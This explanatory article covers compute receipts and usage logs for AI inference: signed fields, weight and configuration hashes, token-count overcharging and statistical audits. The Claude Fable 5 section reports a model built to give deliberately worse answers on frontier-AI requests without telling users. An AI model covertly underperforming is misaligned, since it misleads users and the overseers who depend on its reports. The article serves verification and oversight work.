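# Metering AI inference with compute receipts and usage logs: what can be verified, by whom, and what it costs in privacy

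## What a compute receipt is and who wants one

A compute receipt is a signed record of one use of an AI model. It lists the model that answered, the company that served it, and the amount of computing the answer took. It also includes short fingerprints that tie the record to a particular request and answer. Many such records make up a usage log. Companies that sell access to AI models already keep logs for billing, but Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, points out that operators design their own logs and often don't sign them. An outsider who reads an unsigned log has to trust the operator that its contents are accurate.

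A person who sends a question to a hosted model sees only the text that comes back, which may not be what the advertised model wrote. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service may quietly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker may tamper with the output on its way to the user. Reading the answer closely is not enough to rule this out, because a cheaper model can also write a competent reply.

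### Terms and parties

Inference means running a trained model on a request to produce an answer. Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies usually charge by the token.

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from a one-line question to a file of model weights, into 32 bytes, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. Nobody can feasibly work out the input from the hash alone, but someone who suspects what the input was can hash the guess and compare. A bare hash therefore protects a short or predictable question badly. A commitment fixes this by adding a secret random number r. The company draws r, computes c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function and m is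 the message, and publishes c. Outsiders cannot test their guesses without r, and the company cannot later present a different message, because finding a second pair of values with the same hash is infeasible.

A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a record with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the record was signed with that private key and hasn't been changed since. To confirm who issued a receipt, the checker has to get the public key from somewhere else, because a forger can put a new key in a forged receipt. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft format, therefore treats the enclosed key as evidence of the record's integrity but not of who issued it.

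Compute receipts involve five parties. The developer trains the model. The provider, which may be the same company as the developer, serves the model to users. The cloud provider owns the computers and rents them out. The user sends requests. The checker tests a receipt, and may be the user, a hired auditor, a regulator or a foreign inspector.

### One request, from the user to the chip

From here on, we use the example of an invented provider that offers Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download under Meta's licence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the model's size as 400 billion parameters (individual weights), with roughly 17 billion active for any one token. The provider rents 64 H100 chips, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor, and answers 10 million requests a day, each with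 700 tokens of input and 300 of output. That comes to 10 billion tokens a day and about 116 requests a second.

Such a request leaves the user's device, perhaps passes through a routing service that picks a provider, and arrives at the provider's front end, where software checks the account and counts the tokens. An inference server then groups the request with others and sends the group to the chips that hold the model's weights. The chips process the 700 input tokens and produce the 300 output tokens one after another, and the text returns to the user by the same route.

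Someone could make a record at almost every step. The user can save and hash the request and the answer, which makes later changes to the text detectable but gives no evidence about the model. A router can record which provider and model it chose. The provider can record the account, time and token count at the front end, and the loaded weights, settings and running time at the inference server. In Tsyrulnikov's format, the inference server's software signs the receipt from inside a hardware-isolated environment once the answer is complete.

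Lower-level records show the computing but not the text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that log traces of their own activity, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The cloud provider's rental meter is cruder still. In the example, it shows 64 chips in use for 24 hours, or 1,536 chip-hours a day, whether the chips answered 10 million requests or did something else.

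The provider is the only one of these parties that can see the whole path, and it is usually the party whose word is in doubt. Receipts are hard to design mainly because they need evidence from points the provider does not control, and that evidence covers only part of the path.

### Four purposes

A customer wants the model and the number of tokens it paid for. *TOPLOC*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, observes that companies that benefit from scale usually run the large models, so their customers cannot tell whether a company used the exact model and settings it claims. In the running example, a customer pays for 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick and might get 1,000 tokens from a smaller model. This customer needs proof only about its own requests, and nobody else has to see that proof.

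Auditors have a related worry about which model a service runs over time. An outside evaluator can test a model for dangerous abilities and publish the result, but then cannot confirm that the provider is serving the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting on AI verification that the research organisation FAR.AI hosted with the Center for AI Safety, says that evaluation results no longer hold if the provider has modified the model since the test. A single receipt helps little, because the auditor needs evidence that the same model is handling all the traffic, week after week.

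The workshop summary adds that developers have their own reason to want such proof, since it would reveal tampering by insiders. Anthropic had already publicly committed to building a prototype, and in November 2026 it released one, FlashProve, which generates a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given reply. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that the company has announced no plan to use it in its own products.

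A regulator may want to know how much a model is used and by whom. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this information should come from the companies that own the computers, which largely have it already. It argues that a cloud provider can use non-confidential data about a customer's rented machines to work out what type of work the customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it has consumed. The proposal's case study was US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis but doesn't affect the technical argument. Regulators need an accurate total, so even accurate receipts can mislead them if the provider leaves others out.

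Governments that agree to limit or pace AI development want proof that no undeclared work took place, which is the hardest thing to prove. Baker and colleagues give inspectors two tasks. They must check that the declared uses of large amounts of computing are what the declaring party says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Receipts help mainly with the first task. They help with the second only when someone can compare their total with an independent measure of how much computing the chips could have done.

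An agreement about developing AI should also cover inference, for at least two reasons. The first is that most of the computing it permitted would be inference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research while preserving access to current, safe applications. A state that wanted to cheat would then label forbidden training as permitted inference. The second is that much of the computing used to build a new model is itself inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count among a company's internal inference its coding agents and the trial runs that a model performs during reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model learns from the scores its attempts receive.

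### What people have proposed, and what is in force

The proposals come from separate literatures that rarely use the same terms. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed cloud providers as record keepers. The treaty designs of 2025 would give inspectors several independent sources of evidence, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and staff interviews among theirs. Formats for the receipt itself followed in 2026, mostly from individuals and small firms. *Inference Receipts* (2026), from the company Invariant Systems, appeared in May, Tsyrulnikov's draft in July and *AI Attestation Receipts* in August. Tsyrulnikov posted his draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards, but it is still a working document and expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it.

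Political demand also rose sharply that summer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development once AI systems do much of that work themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By 4 August it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

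The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts traced the appeal to government to competition. They said a company that slows down alone loses ground, so the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. The letter does not mention receipts, logs or any other particular tool. It is evidence of demand for verification in general, and metering competes with other ways of meeting that demand.

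In November 2026 Dean and Larsen published the most direct answer to that demand. Under their plan, each AI company would log every workload and the chip-hours it used. For inference, the entry would include the account behind the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. The company would publish only the share of its computing that went to each broad category, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify the figures. In their illustrative disclosure, 19 per cent of computing serves customers and 64 per cent goes to research that makes models more capable.

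It is disputed whether published totals are enough for this. The post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only high-level aggregates, such as the ratio of training to inference, will not suffice in an agreement between rival states. Dean and Larsen argue that their own baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown under pressure, so they propose additional audit measures.

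No law or treaty in force appears to require publishing a record of every inference, and no major provider appears to do so. Dean and Larsen's plan keeps the individual entries inside the company. TensorCash, a blockchain project, comes closest to full publication. Its developers claim that every generation on their network produces a compact proof that anyone can re-run against the claimed model. Even if this is true, the proofs cover only the work that participants choose to run on that network.

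The tools are also not ready to deploy today, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a writer who disclaims expertise. He thinks a treaty to pause training that took effect now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. If he is right, metering is valuable in a treaty more because it makes it possible to permit ordinary use than because it catches cheats.

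### Five claims that need separate checks

A provider that issues a receipt makes up to five claims. Each can be false in a different way, and checking one can leave the other four unverified.

1. The record is unaltered. The signature settles this, provided that the checker obtained the public key independently. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the contents. A provider can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.

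2. The model is the named one. A receipt can carry a hash of Llama 4 Maverick's weights while a smaller model does the answering. Tsyrulnikov is explicit that the model hash in his format does not by itself prove that those weights were loaded or run.

3. The compute is right. The direction of a likely lie depends on who is asking. A provider that bills by the token gains by turning 300 output tokens into 400, whereas one that works under a usage cap gains by reporting 200. A check built to catch overcharging may therefore miss the error that a regulator fears.

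4. Nothing is missing. The example provider could issue 10 million flawless receipts a day and run another million requests without any. No amount of work on the 10 million will reveal the rest, and the checker has to bring in evidence from outside the log. Customers can mostly ignore this claim, but for a regulator or a treaty partner it is close to the whole question.

5. The use was permitted. This depends on a rule that lies outside the record: whether this user may have access to this model, whether the model had passed its required tests before release, whether the output went on to train a successor. Some of the rules are themselves hard to state. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of the research they want companies to limit, and Baker and colleagues caution that a party can comply verifiably with a technical rule that fails to address the danger behind it.

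## Writing a receipt: the fields and what each one claims

A provider makes its claims in the fields it signs, and a checker can later test only what those fields contain. Some of the information a receipt needs already appears in API responses. Cloudflare's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for customers who reach an Anthropic model through Cloudflare, shows a sample response with the model's name, the reason it stopped writing, and counts of 20 input tokens and 577 output tokens. The response has no signature, so a customer who saved it could not prove to anyone else that it was genuine.

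The table extends such a response into a full receipt for one request to the example provider. Each receipt is about 300 bytes in a compact encoding, so 10 million receipts a day take up about 3 gigabytes.

| Field | Sample value | What the signer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | 16 random bytes | No other receipt has this number |
| Time | 20 November 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | Our clock showed this time when the answer was complete |
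| Provider | example-provider | We served this answer |
| Model requested | llama-4-maverick | The customer asked for this model |
| Model served | llama-4-maverick, build 12, 8-bit | This version answered |
| Weight hash | 32 bytes | The weights came from these files |
| Configuration hash | 32 bytes | This list covers everything else we added or changed |
| Request hash | 32 bytes | We received this request |
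| Answer hash | 32 bytes | We returned this answer |
| Token counts | 700 in, 300 out | The model read and wrote this much |
| Settings | temperature 0.7, seed 4182 | We ran the model this way |
| Signature | 64 bytes | We stand by all of the above |

### Time and provider

The designer of a receipt must choose whether its timestamp records when the request arrived, when the answer was complete, or when the provider signed. Tsyrulnikov's format records the completion time, in whole seconds. The signer's side still supplies that time. In Amazon's Nitro enclaves, one of the two isolated environments the format supports, the software has no independent time source and uses the host computer's clock. A provider close to its monthly usage cap could therefore backdate some receipts to the previous month.

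A checker can limit this by sending a nonce, a fresh random number, with the request. If the number appears in the signed receipt, the provider must have written the receipt after the number arrived. This proves the timing only to the checker who sent the number. An auditor who opens the file a year later did not see the number being sent, so they need an outside timestamp, such as one from a public log that recorded the receipt on the day it was issued.

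Anyone can type the provider's name into a receipt, so the identification depends on the signing key. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, August 2026 draft) points out that someone who steals the key in, say, 2028 can sign receipts dated 2026, and that the format offers no way to tell them from real ones. The draft leaves replacing and cancelling keys to other mechanisms, so a scheme that keeps receipts for years needs such a mechanism from the start.

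### Which model answered

A provider can identify a model by a product name, a version string or a hash of its weights. Customers see and pay for the product name, but it may refer to different models on different days. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving tools in April 2026. Google offers names ending in "latest" and points them to a new model whenever one comes out. Amazon's Bedrock service can pick a model for each prompt by predicting quality and cost. OpenRouter, a routing company, sends a request to another model if the first provider is down, has reached its rate limit or refuses the content.

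Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" with separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that served the answer. Another field records whether the requested name is fixed, a moving alias or a router. Only this last field is compulsory, so a provider could issue a valid route receipt that shows a router was used but omits the model it chose. The sample receipt above therefore makes both model names compulsory.

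A version string narrows the claim to one release. Schmalbach gives the example of an invented legal software company that tests its contract summaries on a model version dated 2 March. By the time a customer complains about a missing exception, the same alias points to a version dated 18 April, which handles exceptions differently. With the version on the receipt, the company can find the cause in minutes. But the provider chooses the string, so it can change the model and keep writing "build 12" without contradicting anything in the record.

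A weight hash is harder to manipulate because it depends on the contents of the files. Tsyrulnikov's format allows three ways to compute it: over a single file, over several files joined in filename order, or over a manifest, which is a list of each file's hash. A manifest can also include the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The receipt must specify the method, or a checker with the right files may compute a different hash.

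Anyone can download the files for Llama 4 Maverick and compare their hash with the one on the receipt. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't compute the hash themselves and can only check whether the one on today's receipt matches last week's. This is still somewhat useful to an auditor who recorded the hash when testing the model, as long as the provider reported it truthfully both times.

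Even a truthful weight hash leaves out several things that change the model's answer, including numerical precision, which the example provider has a strong motive to reduce. The model's 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 400 gigabytes at 8 bits. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so an 8-bit copy fits on one server and a 16-bit copy needs two. If each copy occupies whole servers, the provider's 64 chips can hold eight 8-bit copies instead of four 16-bit ones.

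If the provider loads Meta's 16-bit files and rounds the numbers in memory, the hash of the files stays the same. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hash identifies the stored files and that the model that actually runs may differ from them numerically. If the provider hashes its own 8-bit file instead, the hash is completely different from that of the 16-bit original. A hash can't show that two files are nearly the same, so a checker can't use it to distinguish a careful 8-bit copy from a different model. The receipt should state the precision, and developers could help by publishing hashes of the reduced-precision copies they consider acceptable.

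Changing the system prompt also leaves the weight hash the same. A system prompt is the instructions a provider places before the user's text, usually hidden from the user, and it can change a model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that the new model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors in some respects. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its chat service. Receipts from before and after that update would show the same weight hash.

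In an even clearer example from the same document, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is open to the public and has safeguards that block certain requests, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. A regulator who wants to know which of the two answered a question about software vulnerabilities could learn this from the product name but not from the weight hash, which is the same for both.

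This is why the sample receipt has a configuration hash. The provider lists the precision, the system prompt, any add-on weights, the filters and the routing rules, and hashes the list. It doesn't have to publish the list, since an auditor can read it in confidence and recompute the hash. Anything that varies with each request, such as the date or the user's name, belongs in a separate entry. Otherwise the hash would change every time, and no one could tell from it when the configuration itself had changed.

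### The Claude Fable 5 case

A service can handle requests differently without changing the model name it reports, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. It released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, programs that detect requests on sensitive topics. When a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, the service openly passed it to a less powerful model. For requests about building frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them, Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give deliberately worse answers. According to the original system card, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", a passage Willison quoted the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

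Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had estimated that roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic was affected, which would be 3,000 requests a day in the running example. The company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from a research organisation, quotes the methods that the original card listed: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Each would have passed unnoticed through an ordinary receipt:

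- Modifying the prompt changes the text the model reads and leaves the weights alone.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's internal values while it runs. The weight files stay as they were.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually trains a small set of extra weights that the software loads beside the main ones. The hash changes only if the manifest includes the extra file.

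So a degraded answer and a full one could have had the same product name, version string and weight hash. A configuration hash would have shown the difference if Anthropic had listed the intervention, but a company has little reason to list something it hides from its users.

The visible version is easy to record. According to the system card as revised on 11 June, Anthropic's apps send such a request to the latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8, and name that model to the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason by default, and may ask Anthropic's servers to retry with another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal as a normal response with a category for the policy area. When Opus 4.8 answers, the receipt would list Fable 5 as "model requested" and Opus 4.8 as "model served".

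This case is a reason to require some fields that providers may find awkward to fill in. Schmalbach's format requires a safety field, whose possible values include "none" and "intervened", and a fallback field, because, he reasons, "no fallback" is itself information. A provider can omit an optional field without lying, but if it has to fill in the safety field and writes "none" for 3,000 altered answers a day, it signs 3,000 false statements a day, and any employee who knows about the intervention can show that they are false.

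Forethought worries about interventions that a company does not disclose at all, perhaps aimed at one political party or one person. It wants companies to pledge that they don't use them, and to extend their published standards for model behaviour to the whole deployed system. It concedes that such pledges give rather weak protection until third parties can verify them.

### Request, answer, token counts and settings

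A designer must decide exactly which bytes go into the request hash, because the same request can be written in different ways, each giving a different hash. Two programs can use different spacing, write the number one as "1" or "1.0", or encode an accented letter differently. Chueayen requires a single written form, with field names sorted, spaces between elements removed, whole numbers written without a decimal point, and accented letters left as they are. A provider and a customer who follow these rules get the same hash from the same request.

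The provider also adds to the request before it reaches the model, for example with a system prompt and retrieved documents. Chueayen hashes only the text the customer sent, so that the customer can check the hash. Tsyrulnikov lets the serving software define what it hashes, and lists separate hashes for the user's text, system prompt, retrieved material and tool results as an idea for a later version. A customer needs the hash of what it sent, and an auditor who wants to rerun the request needs the full text that reached the model, so a scheme that serves both has to record both. For short or guessable requests, the provider should also mix a secret random number into the hash.

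The provider signs the answer hash to claim that it returned this text. Tsyrulnikov warns that the two hashes don't prove that the answer is the model's output for that request. A provider could hash a real request and an answer written by a smaller model, and both hashes would match the customer's copies. The answer hash settles later disputes about wording, because if either side alters its copy, that copy will no longer match the hash.

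Customers pay by token count, and a regulator could add up the counts. In the example, the customer can check them by running Maverick's tokeniser, which Meta publishes, over the saved request and answer. The totals should be 700 and 300. This check fails if the provider also charges for text the customer never sees, such as a system prompt or the private reasoning some models write before answering, so the receipt should list those tokens separately. The number of operations per token is a separate calculation, and a token count is of little use for it without the model's identity.

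Settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token, and the seed, which fixes the random choices. Nobody can rerun the request fairly without them. Tsyrulnikov's current format has no fields for them, but he lists them as candidates for a later version. He cautions that a checker generally couldn't confirm them by recomputing the answer, because large-scale inference is not bit-for-bit repeatable. However, a customer can reject any receipt that lists settings it did not ask for. Receipts should also record commercial settings, such as the processing level. OpenAI sells faster "Priority" processing and, according to Schmalbach, may serve some of those requests at the standard level when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. It bills them at the standard rate and marks the response accordingly. A receipt with both the requested and the actual level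 would let the customer count how often this happened.

### What a valid signature shows

The signature covers every field in the table, which makes them look equally reliable, but it doesn't prove that their contents are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, lists treating a tamper-proof record as proof of what it states among the field's common misconceptions. Its example is a permanent blockchain entry stating that model X received input Y and produced Z. Anybody with permission to write to the chain could have posted that entry, so it doesn't establish that X ever ran. According to the survey, proof of execution requires trusted hardware or computationally intensive cryptography.

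Signed receipts have the same weakness. By Tsyrulnikov's own classification, a checker has to trust the signing software for 12 of the 18 fields in his format, including the time, the model's name and version, the running time and the memory used. The checker can test four more against the request, answer, nonce or reference weight hash it already holds, though a matching weight hash shows only that the provider named the right files. The remaining two fields describe the isolated environment and are meaningful only after the checker has examined separate evidence from the hardware.

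In the format's security mode field, the software may sign a claim that it runs in "production" or "evaluation" mode, which nobody can check. Tsyrulnikov tells checkers to give no credit for "production", since a dishonest program would write that too, and to reject "evaluation" if they need production-grade evidence. In an earlier standard-setting effort, the working group removed a field in which a device rated its own security, because such a rating proves nothing.

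Allen and colleagues also argue that even a genuine proof that model X ran would not make its answer trustworthy, because the proof would not show whether the model is good. They do see a use for published hashes of open models, which let users confirm that they have an authentic copy.

Signatures are still useful because a provider that signs a false receipt gives its customer lasting evidence of what it claimed. The provider cannot plausibly deny issuing the receipt unless it claims that someone stole its key. An unsigned log gives the customer no comparable evidence. Signatures are therefore most useful where another method has a fair chance of showing that a receipt is false.

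### The published formats compared

The three formats cover different parts of the sample receipt, and even together they leave out some of it.

| | Tsyrulnikov | Chueayen | Schmalbach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Serving software in isolated hardware | Any holder of a signing key | No signature |
| Model identity | Name, version, weight hash | Name | Requested and served names, both optional |
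| Request hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer hash | Yes | No | No |
| Token counts | No | No | No |
| Settings | No | No | Effort and service level, both optional |
| Room for extra fields | No | No | Yes |
| Status | Draft, expires 6 January 2027 | Draft, expires 9 February 2027 | Position paper |

Chueayen's receipt records a decision about a request, mainly whether the issuer allowed it through to the model or blocked it. This is useful to a company that must show it enforced a policy, but it is little help in metering because the receipt doesn't cover the answer. Schmalbach's receipt gives the best account of routing but has no signature, so anyone who handles the file can edit it. Tsyrulnikov's comes closest to a compute receipt.

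None of them has a field for token counts. Tsyrulnikov includes running time and peak memory, both reported by the software without proof. A provider cannot simply add the counts to either draft, because both require checkers to reject receipts with unknown fields. This rule keeps checking programs simple, but a metering scheme then needs a new version of the format or a second signed record. Schmalbach reserves a place for providers' own fields, where the counts could go.

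The two drafts also have no standing as internet standards. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its record of Tsyrulnikov's draft is marked "Work in Progress", and both drafts state that it is inappropriate to cite them as anything else. The source file of an earlier version of Chueayen's draft gives the submission type as "independent", the label for documents that authors want to publish outside the organisation's own standards process. The file names also indicate that no working group has adopted either draft, since the names of adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf" and these begin with their authors' surnames. Schmalbach maintains his specification on his own website and says that it is not an independent standard.

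### What labelling laws already require

Some governments already require providers to attach a few of these fields to AI-made content to help people recognise it. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires a hidden label in the images, video and audio produced by generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. As far as is feasible, the label must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also cover text. They require hidden data in the content's file that marks it as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

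California's list corresponds closely to the top of the sample receipt. The Chinese list is shorter and has no model version. Neither law requires a weight hash, a token count or a hash of the request, and California's does not apply to the example provider, because Llama 4 Maverick's answers are text. The label is embedded in the content and can be lost when someone takes a screenshot, whereas a receipt is a separate record that stays in the log. A provider required to produce both labels and receipts could put the same identifier on each. Someone who found a suspicious video could then ask the provider for the matching record, but would still have to trust the provider about which model made the video.

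## Measuring the compute in one inference

The sample receipt records 700 input tokens and 300 output tokens, but the computation per token varies with the model and how the provider runs it. A metering scheme can measure tokens, floating-point operations (FLOP), chip-seconds or energy. Customers pay by the token. FLOP are the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform on decimal numbers. Chip-seconds are the number of chips in use multiplied by the seconds they are in use. Energy is the electricity the chips draw.

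| Measure | One request in the example | Who can observe it | Who can recompute it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | Provider; customer for visible text | Anyone with the text and the tokeniser, approximately | Hidden text, alternative ways to split a word |
| FLOP | 3.4 × 10^13 | Provider, with profiling tools | Anyone with the token counts and the model's size | Long contexts, cached prompts, draft models |
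| Chip-seconds | 0.55 on average | Provider; cloud provider sees only the total | Nobody afterwards | Sharing between users, idle time, type of chip |
| Energy | Up to 390 joules | Data-centre operator, for whole racks | Nobody afterwards | Sharing, idle power, cooling |

The last two values are averages. The provider's 64 chips supply about 5.5 million chip-seconds a day, or 0.55 chip-seconds for each of 10 million requests, including idle time. Nvidia rates the H100 at a maximum of 700 watts, so 0.55 chip-seconds use at most 390 joules, or 0.11 watt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

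### Estimating FLOP from tokens

The usual estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each weight takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active weights, so a 1,000-token request takes 2 × 17 billion × 1,000 = 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP. At 10 million such requests a day, the daily total is 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

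The formula needs the active parameters because a small routing component in Maverick selects only a few groups of weights for each token. A checker who put in all 400 billion parameters would get 8 × 10^14 FLOP, almost 24 times too much. Meta publishes the active count for Maverick, but for a closed model the checker has to get it from the developer. The calculation also assumes that the claim about which model ran is true.

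The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. That computation grows with the length of the text. For each new token, it takes roughly 4 × layers × width × preceding tokens FLOP, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside each layer. A model with 48 layers and a width of 5,120 therefore needs about a million FLOP per preceding token. In a 1,000-token request, the average token has about 500 others before it, so attention adds about 5 × 10^8 FLOP, or 1.4 per cent, to the 3.4 × 10^10 that the formula gives per token. A checker can ignore an addition this small.

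With a 100,000-token document, the formula would capture only about 40 per cent of the same model's compute, and attention would account for the rest. Many recent models reduce this extra compute by limiting how far back most of their layers can attend. A checker who meters long documents therefore needs to know the model's design as well as its size.

### Where tokens and work come apart

Providers save computing in ways that a token count does not show, such as prompt caching. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the provider can store the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. If 600 of the 700 input tokens come from the cache, the model processes only 400 tokens, and the FLOP fall to 1.4 × 10^13. A regulator who saw only the total of 1,000 tokens would overestimate the computing by a factor of 2.5.

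Another method uses a draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens in advance. The large model checks them together and keeps the ones it accepts. Suppose it checks 400 proposed tokens to produce an answer of 300. The 100 rejected tokens add 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP, or 10 per cent of the request's total, and the draft model's own computation adds more. The answer still arrives sooner because the large model needs fewer passes, so the method usually lowers the chip-seconds even though it raises the FLOP.

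The chip-seconds a request uses also depend on how many other requests share its server. Suppose each answer in the example takes six seconds. With 116 requests arriving every second, each of the provider's eight servers handles about 87 requests at once. A request that had an eight-chip server to itself for six seconds would use 48 chip-seconds, but when 87 requests share the server, each one's share is 0.55, even though the FLOP per request are the same. To check a chip-second figure for one request, an auditor would have to know which other requests shared the server and agree on a rule for dividing the time between them.

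The time and energy a request takes also depend on how its tokens are split between input and output. A model can read its whole input in a few large passes, but it normally writes one token per pass. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) assume that the energy needed to generate an answer grows in proportion to its length, and they support this with their own measurements and two earlier studies. They also found that the energy needed to evaluate an existing text in a single pass did not depend on its length. So a request with 900 input tokens and 100 output tokens has the same estimated FLOP as the example request but takes much less time and energy to serve.

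An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. A provider that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision can therefore cut its chip-seconds while the estimated FLOP stay the same.

### Why the text does not settle the token count

If a customer recounts a saved answer with the tokeniser and gets a different number from the one on the receipt, that doesn't prove the receipt wrong. The tokeniser has one standard way to split a text, but a model generates its answer token by token and can produce the same text from different tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of the one-word answer "Damascus". The model might generate it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could claim four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same text either way, and only the provider saw which tokens the model generated.

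They then asked whether it would help to make providers disclose the probability of each token, so that customers could reject any split the model would almost never produce. They proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. They also wrote a simple program that looks for a somewhat longer plausible split, since a cheating provider doesn't need the longest one. They tested the program on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site.

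The gain depended heavily on how freely the model could choose each token. Providers often limit the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B and a high temperature of 1.3, the program could overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent when the set probability was 99 per cent, by 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent and by 0.28 per cent at 90 per cent. These results come from one program under simulated conditions, so another method might overcharge by more. They also aren't evidence that any provider cheats this way. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of commercial gateways that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent.

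One remedy is to charge for characters instead of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that a price that adds up the prices of individual tokens removes the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens only if it depends on the characters in the text. The simplest such price is a fixed amount per character, which a provider could set by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character in past answers. In their tests with Llama-3.2-1B, between 92 and 94 per cent of answers stayed profitable under this pricing. The unprofitable ones had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do.

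A receipt can include a character count even if the provider still bills by the token. Anyone who has the text can check the count exactly, without a tokeniser. The count is a poor measure of compute, because compute depends on the number of tokens, but an auditor can use unusual ratios of tokens to characters to decide which receipts to examine.

### A statistical test for visible tokens

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), by members of the same group, describes a way to test a provider's token counts over many answers. A trusted auditor sends ordinary prompts and receives the answers with their reported tokens. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that text. The excess, E, is the reported count minus this average.

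The auditor keeps a running score M that starts at 1. After each answer, the new score is

M × (1 + λE)

where λ is a small constant that sets how strongly each answer counts. An honest provider's excess averages zero, so its score has no tendency to rise. If the provider regularly adds tokens, the score grows exponentially. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest provider at or below 5 per cent, provided that λ is small enough for the score never to turn negative.

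For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If every answer contained exactly one extra token, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens in each, it would take 16. Real answers are noisier, and in experiments with simulated providers and Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers. The researchers also audited each honest provider 150 times and had no false alarms.

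The auditor needs the model's probabilities, or good approximations of them. Anyone can get these for an open model such as Maverick, but the developer of a closed model would have to grant access. The published test also checks only for counts that are too high. Under-reporting lowers the score, so a regulator enforcing a usage cap would have to reverse the test and establish its error rate again.

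### Hidden reasoning tokens

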